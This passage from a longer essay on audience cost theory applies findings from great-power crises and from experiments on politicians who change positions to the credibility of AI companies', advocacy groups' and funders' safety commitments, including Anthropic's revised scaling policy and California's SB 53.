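A leader can also say that the case is unique and sets no precedent. Obama used two of these methods over Syria. His spokesman narrowed the meaning of the red line, and Obama accepted a deal on chemical weapons instead of launching strikes.

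Snyder and Borghard treat these methods as reasons to expect small audience costs, and the survey experiments on justification support that view. Snyder and Borghard add that a threat with an obvious loophole gives its maker less leverage, because the opponent can see the loophole too. But a leader who expected no penalty would have little need for an excuse. The effort governments put into finding one suggests that an undisguised retreat would bring a serious penalty, although some excuses may be meant for allies or opponents rather than voters.

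When a leader backs down and says that the facts have changed, the audience's reaction is particularly informative about what it wants. People who cared only about consistency would reject the explanation and say that the leader should not have made a firm promise in such uncertain circumstances, while people who cared about the policy would be glad that he had noticed the change.

### Trachtenberg's great-power crises

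The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012), which examined about a dozen crises between great powers and found no evidence that audience costs had mattered in them. According to the course notes *Audience costs (Week 7)*, his cases include two crises of the 1930s, over the Rhineland and Czechoslovakia, and several from the early Cold War: Turkey and Iran in 1946, the blockade of Berlin in 1948, and Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962.

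Trachtenberg also discusses the Agadir crisis of 1911, in which Germany sent a gunboat to Morocco and the British minister David Lloyd George responded with a public warning in a speech at the Mansion House in London. Trachtenberg accepts that the speech had a major effect on the outcome. But he argues that British leaders only wanted Germany to know that they would fight if it asked for too much, and were not trying to make their own retreat politically impossible. He finds that during the Berlin Blockade, the American government had no interest in using audience costs to make its threats credible, because it didn't much want to make threats at all.

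The Berlin example is good evidence that leaders often avoid tying their hands. The Agadir case is harder to interpret, because a public warning can make retreat damaging even if the speaker doesn't intend it to. To rule out audience costs at Agadir, a historian would need to know why the Germans believed the speech.

Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, divided Trachtenberg's case into the claims that democratic leaders can use audience costs to tie their hands but prefer not to, that opponents ignore such commitments when leaders do make them, and that other factors explain the outcomes better. Slantchev objected that the theory doesn't say democracies are better at generating audience costs, so criticism on that point doesn't apply to it. This is true of the basic mechanism, which any leader who faces a penalty for backing down can use. But Fearon did expect democracies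 to have the advantage, and without that expectation the theory makes fewer testable predictions.

### Can missing evidence count against the theory?

Gartzke and Lupu replied to both case studies in *Still Looking for Audience Costs* (2012). They had doubts about the theory themselves but thought this kind of history could not settle the matter. In their view, the theory describes a mechanism (how a public threat becomes credible) rather than an effect, such as democracies winning more of their disputes. They compared the problem to a drug trial, which can show that a drug relieves symptoms without showing how.

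Gartzke and Lupu doubt that process tracing, which should be good at showing how something happened, works for audience costs, because so much depends on what leaders intended. A leader who planned to use public opinion to make it harder for himself to back down would have reason to keep the plan out of the record, since voters who learned of it might not punish him. He might also be too busy to record it or not understand his own motives. The theory requires only that he sense a connection between his words, his later actions and the public's reaction.

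They also criticize the choice of cases. Studying crises where audience costs should be most visible tests whether those costs matter more there than in other crises. It doesn't test Fearon's prediction that democracies back down less often, or show that leaders can't use public threats to send credible signals.

This second criticism is only partly fair. Snyder and Borghard were disputing Fearon's claim that domestic audiences are "crucial" to how crises unfold, and favorable cases are a sensible place to test a claim about importance. Four crises can't show that the mechanism never operates, but Snyder and Borghard accept that audiences may sometimes punish leaders for inconsistency.

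The point about missing records is stronger, but it raises the worry that nothing in an archive could count against the theory. Gartzke and Lupu concede that the difficulty of testing the theory is a fair criticism of it. But their argument covers only the intentions of the leader who makes the threat. Officials in the threatened government have no similar reason for silence. If they believed that the opposing leader could not back down because of his voters, they would want their own government to know. It is therefore evidence against the theory when their papers discuss his army and his allies but never his voters. Katagiri and Min's study of White House documents used the target's records in this way.

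Historians can look for evidence of other parts of the mechanism too. Complaints about a broken threat have to be public to hurt a leader. Gartzke and Lupu suggest testing whether voters know enough about a crisis to realize that their leader has backed down, since people who never heard the threat can't punish him for dropping it. Kennedy's recordings show that officials do sometimes talk frankly about elections and impeachment, so if equally full records of another crisis contain no such talk, that is some evidence that officials weren't worried about either.

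Defenders of audience cost theory could answer contrary evidence by saying that leaders avoid the retreats that would be punished, that leaders conceal their reasons for making threats, or that the lack of a democratic advantage is irrelevant. Each reply is reasonable alone. The theory becomes untestable only if its defenders use all of them at once, because together they would fit almost any history.

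### A leader who did not see it coming

In 2021 Jayme Schlesinger and Jack Levy published a study of an older case that had seemed to show the punishment Snyder and Borghard could not find. In July 1863 the British prime minister, Viscount Palmerston, warned in Parliament that anyone who attacked Denmark's rights by force would have to fight more than Denmark. Prussian and Austrian armies marched into the disputed duchies of Holstein and Schleswig in February 1864, but Britain did not fight. That July the House of Lords passed a motion of censure, and a similar motion narrowly failed in the House of Commons.

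Schlesinger and Levy set out to study how a legislature imposes audience costs. They found that much of the opposition had begun before anyone defied the threat. It came from members of Palmerston's own Liberal Party and from Queen Victoria, who thought the policy unwise, partly because Britain lacked allies. The Queen privately shared this view with foreign leaders. The domestic audience weakened the threat while it was still in force, a possibility the standard models leave out. Palmerston was popular enough to win re-election and remained prime minister until his death in October 1865.

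Schlesinger and Levy also found no sign that Palmerston had considered how people at home might react when he made the threat. Gartzke and Lupu would reply that he could have considered it without leaving a record. But he made a firm public threat without first securing support from his party or from other countries, which also suggests he hadn't considered it. His successor, Lord John Russell, had been a hawk but adopted a much more cautious foreign policy. Schlesinger and Levy infer that leaders may have to learn about audience costs from experience. If so, these costs can't deter a leader's first rash promise, though they may deter the next one. Russell may also have learned a different lesson, that it is unwise to threaten Prussia without allies.

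### Weighing the cases together

Hiroyuki Hoshiro's 2026 review of the evidence, *Thirty Years of the Audience Cost Theory*, relates the division between correlations and mechanisms to scientific realism, the view that good theories describe real things and processes, including ones that nobody can observe directly. In July 2026, Shiping Tang published *The Empirical Evidence of Audience Costs Theory*, which combines the evidence from case studies in what Tang calls a quasi-meta-analysis based on Bayesian logic.

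In Bayesian reasoning, evidence favors one explanation over a rival to the extent that the evidence is more likely under the first. *Bayesian reasoning for qualitative replication analysis* points out that case studies often omit this comparison and show only that their explanation is consistent with the evidence. Khrushchev's withdrawal, for example, is consistent with audience costs, but it is about as likely if he feared American military power, so it hardly favors either explanation.

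By the same logic, Gartzke and Lupu's point about records matters a great deal. Suppose that a historian studies twelve crises and finds no document in which a leader mentions using audience costs. If leaders used them in all twelve and would have recorded it half the time, the chance of finding nothing is 1 in 4,096, so the lack of documents would be very strong evidence against the claim that they did. If they would have recorded it only one time in ten, the chance is 28 per cent. Someone who initially thought this claim and the claim that audience costs played no part were equally likely would still give it a 22 per cent chance of being true.

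A more modest claim is harder to refute. If leaders used audience costs in a third of the twelve crises and recorded doing so half the time, the chance of finding no record in any of them is 11 per cent. These figures also depend on each crisis being independent evidence. If leaders everywhere keep quiet for the same reason, finding no record in twelve crises may be little more informative than finding none in one.

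Sawada and colleagues judge that there is stronger evidence that audience costs exist than that they are usually large enough to commit a leader to a threat. The case histories fit that judgment. Kennedy worried that he had made a threat he might not carry out, but no leader in these crises clearly went to war because of such a worry.

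## From states to organizations: what would have to be true

A company that promises to hold back a dangerous AI model resembles a president who draws a red line. For audience cost theory to apply to the company, its promise has to be definite enough to break. Somebody has to notice the breach and be able to punish it, as Weeks required of the officials around a dictator. The prospect of punishment also has to change what someone does. Either the company keeps a commitment it would rather drop, or other people rely on the commitment because they know the company would be punished for dropping it.

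| | AI company | Advocacy group | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it commits to | Its own conduct, such as testing models before release | A view of what others should do, such as a law it campaigns for | Fields it will support, and grants for a fixed term |
| Who is likely to notice a reversal | Staff, and specialists who compare versions of its policies | Members, allied groups and lawmakers | Grantees, when their money stops |
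| How they can punish it | Resign, buy elsewhere, sue or regulate | Stop giving, or leave a coalition | Hardly at all, unless they supply the money |
| Who may rely on the commitment | Governments, recruits and rival companies | Allies who take the same stand | Organizations that hire people or start projects |

### Promises, positions and escape clauses

Of the three, only the company has clearly made a promise. An advocacy group that campaigns for a ban is saying what it thinks governments should do. Its supporters may feel let down if it changes its mind, but it never promised not to. A funder that names a field as a priority falls in between, because organizations may plan around the announcement even if it guarantees them nothing.

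Some company promises are explicit. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). But the companies were to set those thresholds themselves, so anyone who wants to punish a breach may first have to convince others that one occurred.

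A promise can also be narrow in scope. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) describes commitments that seven companies made in July 2023. These applied to models more powerful overall than the industry's current frontier, and the companies intended to follow them only until regulation covered the same issues. A company could release a model no stronger than its rivals' with very little testing without breaking its word.

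Many commitments come with a right to revise them. Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, included a promise to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund point out that this promise had always been conditional, because a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if competitors were not meeting similar standards. Many people still thought the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct them. Because audiences punish an organization for breaking the promise they think it made, a right to revise protects it only from people who knew about that right, and they had the least reason to believe the promise.

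A promise can also be so loose that nobody could catch the organization breaking it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that under the revised policy Anthropic promises to make a good argument for releasing a model, and also decides what counts as one.

### Who would notice a reversal

Eden's ultimatum over Suez was widely known in Britain, but few people read a company's safety framework, and fewer compare it with last year's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that some of xAI's and Google DeepMind's updates to their frameworks made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. Without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders struggle to tell whether a company has learned something or backed down. Anthropic did explain its 2026 revision at length, presenting it as the result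 of more than two years' experience with the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

A company can also leave its policy unchanged and stop following it, which outsiders are even less likely to spot. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, argues for independent checks on AI companies' safety practices and cites research from several industries in which audits made organizations' claims more credible than self-reporting alone.

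Advocacy groups and funders can retreat quietly too. A group can stop mentioning a demand without withdrawing it, and a funder can let grants expire one at a time. Each grantee will notice, but may blame its own application.

### Audiences that leave instead of voting

Voters who are angry enough can remove a president. A company's customers and staff, or a charity's donors, mostly can't remove anyone, but they can leave. They usually give something up by leaving, and their departure changes the audience. If the donors who care most about a commitment leave when a group abandons it, the group faces a more forgiving set of donors the next time it wants to change course.

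A threat to leave has the same credibility problem as any other threat. *Owning What Can Quit* (2026) analyzes such threats at academic journals, where editors may object to an owner's plan. Suppose leaving would bring the editors gains worth 7 and losses worth 10. They will stay, and an owner who knows this can ignore their complaints. Now suppose they create an audience cost for themselves by publicly pledging to resign if the owner goes ahead, and breaking the pledge would lose them 5 in credibility. Leaving now gains them 7 and avoids that loss of 5, for a total of 12 against losses of 10, so their threat is believable. If the plan is worth 20 to the owner and losing the editors would do damage worth 30, the owner drops the plan and nobody resigns.

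Resigning after the decision works much less well than pledging beforehand to resign. An owner who correctly foresees a walkout goes ahead only if the plan is worth at least as much as the loss, so winning back some of the editors later can't justify giving up the plan. In the model, an owner who gives in after a walkout must have misjudged something beforehand. The same reasoning suggests that AI company staff who care about a safety promise would have more influence if they jointly pledged, before the company dropped it, to resign if it did than if they resigned one by one afterwards.

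Most organizations also have several audiences that want opposite things. When a company abandons a promise to delay a model, its safety researchers may leave while its investors welcome the decision. An advocacy group that moderates its demands may lose members but gain the attention of lawmakers. An organization that backs down can therefore lose support from one audience and still benefit overall.

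Funders have the least to fear from backing down. The organizations that suffer most when a funder leaves a field usually hope that funder will give them money again, so they have good reason to keep quiet. The people who supply a funder's money can punish it, but there may be only one or two of them. As Schelling observed of bets, it is easier to get released from a commitment to one person than from a commitment to many.

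California is now an audience with legal powers over AI companies. Its SB 53, passed in 2025, requires AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it, according to Mayer Brown (2025). A developer that makes a material change has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists civil penalties among the law's provisions. The state can therefore punish a company that secretly ignores its framework, but a company that openly weakens its framework mainly has to publish a justification.

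### Signalling theory applied to AI

Even if an audience could punish a reversal, outsiders learn nothing from the commitment unless they believe the audience would. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) considers the ethical principles that AI developers publish. These can be cheap talk, since a company that only wants to please customers and regulators can adopt the same principles as a sincere one. The paper recommends looking for signals that are difficult to send unless they are true.

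That October, CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner. The brief sorts signals about AI by when the sender bears their costs. Besides tying hands and sinking costs, it uses two categories that Quek had introduced, installment costs and reducible costs. It gives examples of each for private companies.

| Type of signal | When the sender pays | Example for an AI company |
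|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only on backing down | Releasing key information about its models, such as their dangerous capabilities |
| Sunk costs | Immediately | Investing in facilities for testing models |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Committing to monitor incidents in real time |
| Reducible costs | Immediately, but later conduct can offset them | Publishing impact assessments and the results of internal audits |

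Publishing information is an awkward example of tying hands, because a company can't take back what it has published and so has nothing left to back down from. Publishing ties a company's hands only if it has promised to keep doing so, or if the information would help others catch it breaking some other promise. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also cautions that companies may think about these costs differently from governments. A company might regard a week of hostile headlines as an ordinary part of doing business.

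Toner was on OpenAI's board when the brief came out, and it presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's. Fortune (2024) reported that she later said Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had responded by lying to other board members to try to push her off the board. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. If her account is right, insiders who judge their organization in public run a risk much like that of the ministers Weeks describes, who fear moving against a dictator alone.

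Later work has mostly concerned governments. CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023) describes an article by Daniels about the Biden administration's executive order on AI. In their study of American promises of restraint, Patell and Guest identify two difficulties that also apply to companies. In what they call the power shift problem, a penalty that would hurt today may seem trivial once AI has made the promiser much richer or stronger. In the type shift problem, the people who made a promise may be replaced, or may come to want different things as their power grows.

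They also doubt that sunk costs could reassure anyone in the case they study. An aggressive government has even more to gain from being trusted than a restrained one, so it would willingly pay the same price. A careless AI company might likewise fund a large safety team if this kept regulators away. (The team could still do useful work, whatever the company's motive for hiring it.)

Patell and Guest see more promise in a reducible cost such as an escrow arrangement, in which a government hands over assets and gets them back only if it keeps its word. This resembles Schelling's bet with a third party, and it works whether or not the public cares. A company could in principle do the same, but a deposit smaller than the profit from breaking the promise would not deter the company, just as low audience costs fail to stop some of Sawada and colleagues' defenders from bluffing.

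### Telling an audience cost from disagreement

For organizations, the audience cost is the reaction to one that reversed, minus the reaction to one that held the new position all along.

In an invented example, an advocacy group that had called for a pause in AI development drops the demand and campaigns for licensing instead, and 25 per cent of its donors leave. A second group has always campaigned for licensing, and 10 per cent of its donors leave in the same period. The audience cost is the difference, 15 percentage points. The other 10 per cent of the first group's donors would have left anyway, because some donors dislike licensing and others drift away every year.

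This comparison can mislead because the two groups attracted different donors. People who wanted a pause gave to the first group and never joined the second. Some of those who leave the first group object to licensing and would not mind a change of position they agreed with, so the 15 points would include some policy disagreement. A better comparison would describe the two groups to randomly chosen people from the same pool of donors, as Tomz did with his two presidents.

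An audience cost also doesn't mean the change was a mistake. If the licensing campaign brought in new donors equal to 30 per cent of the old ones, the first group would end up with 5 per cent more donors than before. It would have had even more if it had supported licensing from the start.

Another test compares reversals in opposite directions. An audience that punishes an organization for becoming less cautious but praises it for becoming more cautious is mostly expressing policy disagreement, since both reversals are equally inconsistent. The table gives invented approval ratings from an audience that favors caution.

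| | Less cautious position | More cautious position |
|---|---|---|
| Organization held it all along | 35% | 75% |
| Organization switched to it | 25% | 70% |

An organization that abandons the cautious position falls from 75 to 25 per cent. Of that 50-point loss, 40 points are policy disagreement and only 10 are the audience cost, the penalty for breaking its word. An organization that moves the other way rises from 35 to 70 per cent, despite an audience cost of 5 points.

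This suggests a way to estimate the penalty when nobody can find an organization that held the new position all along. If the audience cared only about policy, the loss and the gain would be equal. Half the difference between them, (50 − 35)/2 = 7.5 points, is the average of the two audience costs.

The two kinds of reversal can differ in other ways, however. A company usually makes money by relaxing a safety rule, so people may suspect its motives more than if it had tightened one. People may also have relied on the strict rule, for instance by taking a job at the company, while few would have relied on a lax one. Both differences would make the audience cost larger for moves toward less caution. So although a lopsided reaction is good evidence of policy disagreement, it doesn't show that the audience cost is zero.

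### Credibility against learning

A penalty that makes a promise believable also discourages an organization from acting on new evidence. Suppose a company promises not to release a model until it passes a test, and keeping the promise will cost the company 6 units. There is a 70 per cent chance that the test will prove useful and keeping the promise will be worth 10 units to the public. Otherwise the test will prove misleading, and keeping the promise will do 5 units of harm by taking staff away from better precautions.

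If the penalty for breaking the promise is 4, the company breaks it whether or not the test is useful, and the public gets nothing. If the penalty is 8, the company always keeps the promise, and the public gets 5.5 on average. The public does better with the larger penalty in this example, but it would get 7 if the company dropped the test only when it was misleading.

A penalty can also make an organization reluctant to look for evidence. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous capability level, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Such a company can technically keep its promise by interpreting ambiguous results in its own favor. An advocacy group has a similar reason not to commission a study that might undermine its main demand.

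Mowshowitz thinks an organization that goes back on a promise should be penalized even if it had a strong reason, because other people relied on the promise and will find the organization harder to trust. But he doesn't want companies to keep bad promises merely because they made them. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic was right to abandon an unworkable policy and that people should still hold it accountable for breaking its promises.

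These two views are compatible because the penalty is meant to influence the decision to make a commitment, which is also why Ashworth and Ramsay's citizens penalize a leader who settles. Penalizing a company can't improve a bad promise it has already made, but it may make the next company think harder before making one. Mowshowitz also argues, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that companies should accept some real drawbacks from rules that now seem dumb, and that changes prompted by a pending event should need an especially strong justification. A company with a finished model to sell is badly placed to judge whether the rule against selling it is out of date.

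On the other side, Mowshowitz reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's revision, thinks companies don't know enough about the future to choose binding commitments wisely. Williams and Freund think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. If critics are harsher about an announced retreat than a quiet one, companies will learn to retreat quietly. A rival that never promised to pause faces no audience cost for carrying on, so heavy penalties may lead companies to promise less or make vaguer promises.

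The case for penalties is strongest when a company benefited from its promise, for example by recruiting people who would not otherwise have joined. It is much weaker for an advocacy group's policy positions. Lawmakers consult such a group for its best current judgment, and they get worse advice if it can't change its mind without losing its donors.

### Saying in advance when a commitment will change

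An organization can ease this conflict by saying at the outset what would make it change course. The company in the example could promise to use the test unless independent reviewers find it misleading. If they do, the company can drop the test without breaking its word. The penalty of 8 still applies in every other case, so the public gets the full 7.

The result depends on how well the condition works. If the company gets the test declared misleading in more than about a fifth of the cases where it is useful, the public's average benefit falls below 5.5, and a rigid promise would have been better. So it matters a great deal who decides whether the condition has been met.

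Stating conditions in advance also makes a later explanation easier to believe. In the survey experiments, people largely forgave a president who cited new facts and the agreement of experts, but they had no reason to doubt him. An organization that does this names the relevant evidence before it has a motive to invent any. California's law requires a justification only after a company has changed its framework, when it already knows what it wants to justify.

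The old escape clause in Anthropic's policy shows how such a condition can go wrong. It was in a footnote, where readers could easily miss it, and Mowshowitz complains that a company should say so if its commitment depends on what others do. The condition also became easier to meet. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version mentioned an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was likely to cause a global catastrophe. The next version covered any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. That might often be true in a competitive industry, and outsiders would struggle to check it.

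For advocacy groups and funders, the conditions can be simpler. A group can call for a pause "until independent testers can reliably detect dangerous capabilities", which tells its donors from the start what would change its mind. A funder can promise its grantees two years' notice before it leaves a field. This gives them time to find other money and leaves the funder free to go.

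## Evidence on politicians, companies and charities that change position

Few organizations issue ultimatums, but many change a policy position, so a politician who switches sides on a domestic issue is a closer comparison for them than a president in a crisis. Psychologists have known since 1979 that people tend to think less of someone who changes their mind. That year, Allgeier and colleagues showed students the answers a stranger had given to the same survey on two occasions, as Fritz recounts in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*. Students who saw that some answers had changed thought the stranger weaker, more indecisive and a worse leader. The researchers called this "the waffle phenomenon".

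### Politicians who switch sides

In *When is Changing Policy Positions Costly for Politicians?*, Doherty, Dowling and Miller (2016) asked people about Mark Jones, an invented state representative running for Congress. In their first experiment, some respondents read only his current positions, while others also read that he had changed his mind about abortion, either the year before or twenty years before. In the second, the change was always recent, but the issue was either abortion, the retirement age, nuclear power or sending ground troops to fight Islamic State. Respondents then rated Jones and said how likely they were to vote for him.

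The penalty for changing position varied by issue, and respondents minded an old change less than a recent one. On abortion and ground troops, they clearly preferred a politician who had switched to their side over one who had always been on the other side. This preference was weaker on nuclear power, and on the retirement age it could easily have been due to chance.

Agreement with a politician's new position can therefore outweigh the penalty for switching, but it doesn't seem to remove it. Doherty and colleagues found no evidence that people who agreed with Jones's new position minded the switch less than others did, though they could not rule out that opposing effects had cancelled each other out. This is why a politician can lose support overall by moving to the majority's side.

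Suppose every voter rates a politician 10 points higher for agreeing with them and 4 points lower for changing position. The 4 points are the audience cost, and the 10 points reflect policy agreement. A politician who switches gains 6 points with each voter who prefers the new position and loses 14 with each voter who prefers the old one, so the switch breaks even only if 70 per cent prefer the new position. If a fifth of voters have no opinion on the issue, they still take off 4 points for the switch, and the politician needs 75 per cent of the remaining voters to prefer the new position.

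Doherty and colleagues also concluded that switching positions may hurt a politician unless a supermajority supports the new position. When they assumed an evenly divided public, a switch on abortion lowered the politician's rating by 0.229 on their scale. The drop almost vanished when they assumed that 40 per cent strongly supported the new position, 40 per cent only somewhat opposed it and the rest didn't care.

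According to Robison (2016), in *The Role of Elite Accounts in Mitigating the Negative Effects of Repositioning*, work by Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling similarly suggests that voters would hardly punish a politician for adopting a position that the constituency overwhelmingly favors on a prominent issue. Tomz and Van Houweling have also linked accusations of flip-flopping to gridlock, since politicians who fear the accusation are less free to compromise.

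Robison ran two experiments on whether explaining a change of position helps a politician. In the first, 1,550 American adults read about an unnamed candidate's position on an immigration bill. In the second, 1,078 people read about a member of Congress and a patent bill. The table shows how many standard deviations each version of the politician fell below the comparison group. That group read about a candidate who never changed position in the first experiment, and about a representative whose past positions weren't mentioned in the second.

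| What respondents read | Immigration bill | Patent bill |
|---|---|---|
| Switched, no reason given | −0.30 | −0.40 |
| Switched, less effective reason | −0.26 (weighing the bill's effects) | −0.15 (personal conscience) |
| Switched, more effective reason | −0.15 (fairness) | −0.04 (new information) |
| Accused of switching, but cleared | not tested | −0.28 |

A drop of 0.30 would move a politician from the middle of the ratings to below about 62 per cent of them. This loss is noticeable, but a good explanation recovered half of it in the first experiment and nearly all of it in the second.

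The reason the explanations worked is less clear. Robison expected them to persuade people that the new policy was better or that the politician had good motives, but found little evidence of either. Respondents who read the patent story did not learn which side the representative had taken, so they had no new position to be persuaded of. Those who read that new information had prompted the switch still put more weight on motives such as winning re-election than on the representative's policy views. They seem to have accepted a respectable reason while suspecting another. As in the foreign-policy experiments, no opponent challenged the reason given.

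The last row of the table fits poorly with the idea that audience costs keep politicians consistent. Respondents read that the fact-checking organization PolitiFact had investigated the accusation of switching and cleared the representative, but the accusation still did more than two-thirds as much damage as a real switch. Standing firm protects politicians less if opponents can inflict most of the penalty anyway by accusing them of switching.

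Interest groups make a later switch easier to prove by asking politicians to sign pledges. The American campaigner Grover Norquist, for example, asks them to pledge not to raise taxes. Tomz and Van Houweling argue, in a paper abstract reproduced by the Washington Monthly, that such pledges give groups another way to obtain credible commitments, besides picking out true believers and dealing with the same politicians repeatedly. A signed pledge leaves little room to argue about what the politician promised, and the group that collected it has good reason to publicize a breach.

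### Dropping a principle

Tamar Kreps, Kristin Laurin and Anna Merritt tested in 2017 whether it is worse to abandon a moral position than a practical one. Fradera (2018) describes one of their fifteen studies in *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance*. Nearly 800 people read about a member of Congress who took a position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage, either as "a matter of justice" or for a practical reason such as the cost of changing government systems. They then learned that the politician had changed sides, again for moral or practical reasons.

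Every politician in this comparison changed position, so the study measured only the extra penalty for having started from a moral position, not the whole penalty for changing. Fritz reports the results of all the studies.

| Leaders who began with a moral position seemed | Statistically significant | In the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|
| More hypocritical | 11 of 15 studies | 15 of 15 |
| Less effective | 5 of 15 studies | 14 of 15 |
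| Less worthy of support | 3 of 5 studies | 4 of 5 |

If a moral starting point had no effect on how effective a leader seemed, the chance of at least 14 of the 15 studies pointing in the predicted direction would be about 1 in 2,000. The effect is probably real but modest, which is why many individual studies did not detect it. People are more willing to call a leader who changes a moral position a hypocrite than to withdraw their support.

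Respondents who agreed with the new position were only slightly less likely to see hypocrisy. Appealing to the same value as before didn't help much either. A leader who had supported the death penalty as a matter of justice still seemed hypocritical after later opposing it because justice meant never risking an innocent life. A transformative experience, such as spending time with a prisoner on death row, made the leader seem braver but no less hypocritical. The pattern was the same for business leaders.

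These results are less favorable to politicians who change position than Robison's, partly because the studies measured different things. Giving a reason for the change can improve a politician's overall rating without removing the suspicion of hypocrisy. Fritz also argues that survey respondents lack the clues people normally use to judge sincerity, such as a leader's tone of voice and behavior over time. Continuing to defend the new position after it becomes unpopular would be better evidence of sincerity than any statement.

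Fritz also raises the possibility that leaders who fear the accusation may keep defending a view they no longer hold, and so become hypocrites. In that case, the audience cost would have stopped them only from admitting that they had changed their minds.

In a 2007 study of real elections in twenty-three democracies over forty years, the political scientist Margit Tavits found that voters did not mind when parties shifted on practical matters, mainly the economy, but punished shifts on matters of principle such as abortion. Because of the selection problem, the true penalty for abandoning a principle may be larger than Tavits could observe.

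Tavits distinguished between kinds of issues, while Kreps and colleagues distinguished between the reasons people gave for their positions. An organization can't easily change the kind of issue it works on, but it can choose its reasons. A charity might oppose a pesticide because poisoning rivers is wrong, or because present evidence suggests that the damage outweighs the benefit to farmers. If new research finds the pesticide harmless, the second argument is much easier to withdraw, although the first may have attracted more supporters. According to Neuroscience News' *Mind Changing Can Be Risky*, Kreps warned leaders against taking moral positions merely to please a moralizing audience, because this could backfire if they later need to change their view.

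### Credit that the speaker did not deserve

The leading explanation for this anger comes from research on hypocrisy. Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) argue in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* that people dislike hypocrites for sending a false signal. Someone who condemns cheating leads others to assume that he doesn't cheat. In their experiments, a person who condemned bad behavior seemed more moral than one who said outright that he behaved well. A hypocrite therefore gains a reputation he hasn't earned, and respondents judged him more harshly than someone who lied directly about his own conduct.

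Their last experiment separated deception from inconsistency by including "honest" hypocrites, who condemned an act while admitting that they did it themselves. Respondents did not think badly of these hypocrites, even though their words and deeds conflicted as much as any other hypocrite's. This suggests that people do not dislike inconsistency for its own sake.

A leader who changes her mind may have been sincere both times. But the audience can't see her earlier beliefs, and a principle she gives up easily looks like one she never held. On this account, the audience takes back the credit it gave her for having principles. If so, an organization would suffer most when it has condemned others for something it later does itself, and less if it was open about its doubts from the start.

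*The function of hypocrisy norms* argues that societies have a rule against hypocrisy because they need reliable moral signals. This explanation resembles Ashworth and Ramsay's account of why voters penalize bluffing.

Jacob Teeny, Richard Petty and Jaroth Lanzalotta suspected a rival explanation, that people are simply more surprised when someone abandons a view that seemed certain. Kellogg Insight's *Surprising role of surprise in hypocrisy* describes their first test, in which participants read about a man who opposed capital punishment, either because it was wrong or because it was too expensive. They then learned that he had voted to allow it, and rated their surprise and his hypocrisy. If surprise explains the difference, moral language is risky mainly because it sounds certain, and a group that made a practical forecast with complete confidence would face the same risk when it changed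 its mind.

### From broken promises to lost votes

*When Do Broken Campaign Promises Matter?* (2025) found that broken promises had limited effects, even though a politician who breaks one goes back on a commitment as well as an opinion. In four experiments with about 7,000 people in two countries, broken promises lowered people's opinion of how a leader had handled the issue the promise concerned, but did little to change their opinion of the leader's overall performance. Broken promises also mattered less to people who already had strong views of the leader.

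Researchers disagree about the role of party loyalty. In the same four experiments, people excused broken promises by leaders on their own side but not by leaders on the other side. But in *The Influence of Partisanship on Assessments of Promise Fulfillment and Accountability*, Bonilla (2024) found that people distinguished between kept and broken promises only when the politician belonged to their own party. Both findings may be right if people are so hostile to the other party's politicians that keeping a promise doesn't improve their opinion. Bonilla's respondents also took promise-keeping into account when she asked about accountability but not approval, so a study that measures only approval could miss the penalty for breaking a promise.

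Keeping a promise can also lose a government support. *Asymmetric Accountability* describes two experiments, with 13,000 and 10,000 participants, that used a government's real election pledges. Broken pledges often affected support more than kept ones did. But keeping a pledge sometimes lost more support among the government's opponents than it gained among its supporters, because the opponents had never wanted the policy.

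Voters also make allowances for circumstances. Ylisalo, Matthieß and colleagues (2025), in *Election Pledges in Multiparty Governments*, found that people in Finland and Germany were more accepting of an unfulfilled pledge when the coalition's make-up had been an obstacle, whatever they thought of the pledge.

These experiments measured what people said about a politician, and none observed a vote in a real election. In laboratory elections, some players have paid to vote against a candidate who broke a promise, even when the broken promise cost them nothing. *Expanding retrospective voting to pledges* notes that the first studies of real elections found no sign that voters punished broken pledges, although those studies covered particular countries and single economic promises. Other researchers have since reported that governing parties lose votes when they fail to keep their promises.

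Low expectations may explain some of the weakness. Politicians keep about 67 per cent of their promises on average, according to research that Bonilla cites, but voters expect them to break their word. An audience that never believed a promise has little reason to be angry when the politician breaks it. Making such a promise also helps the politician less.

### Climate targets that disappeared

Companies' climate targets can be used to test how audiences actually respond to missed commitments. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies that had promised to reduce their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. It counted a target as failed if the company reported in 2021 that it had missed it, and as disappeared if the company had stopped reporting on it before then without having met it.

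| Outcome of the target | Companies | Share | Covered by the media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 61% | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 8% | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 31% | 0 |

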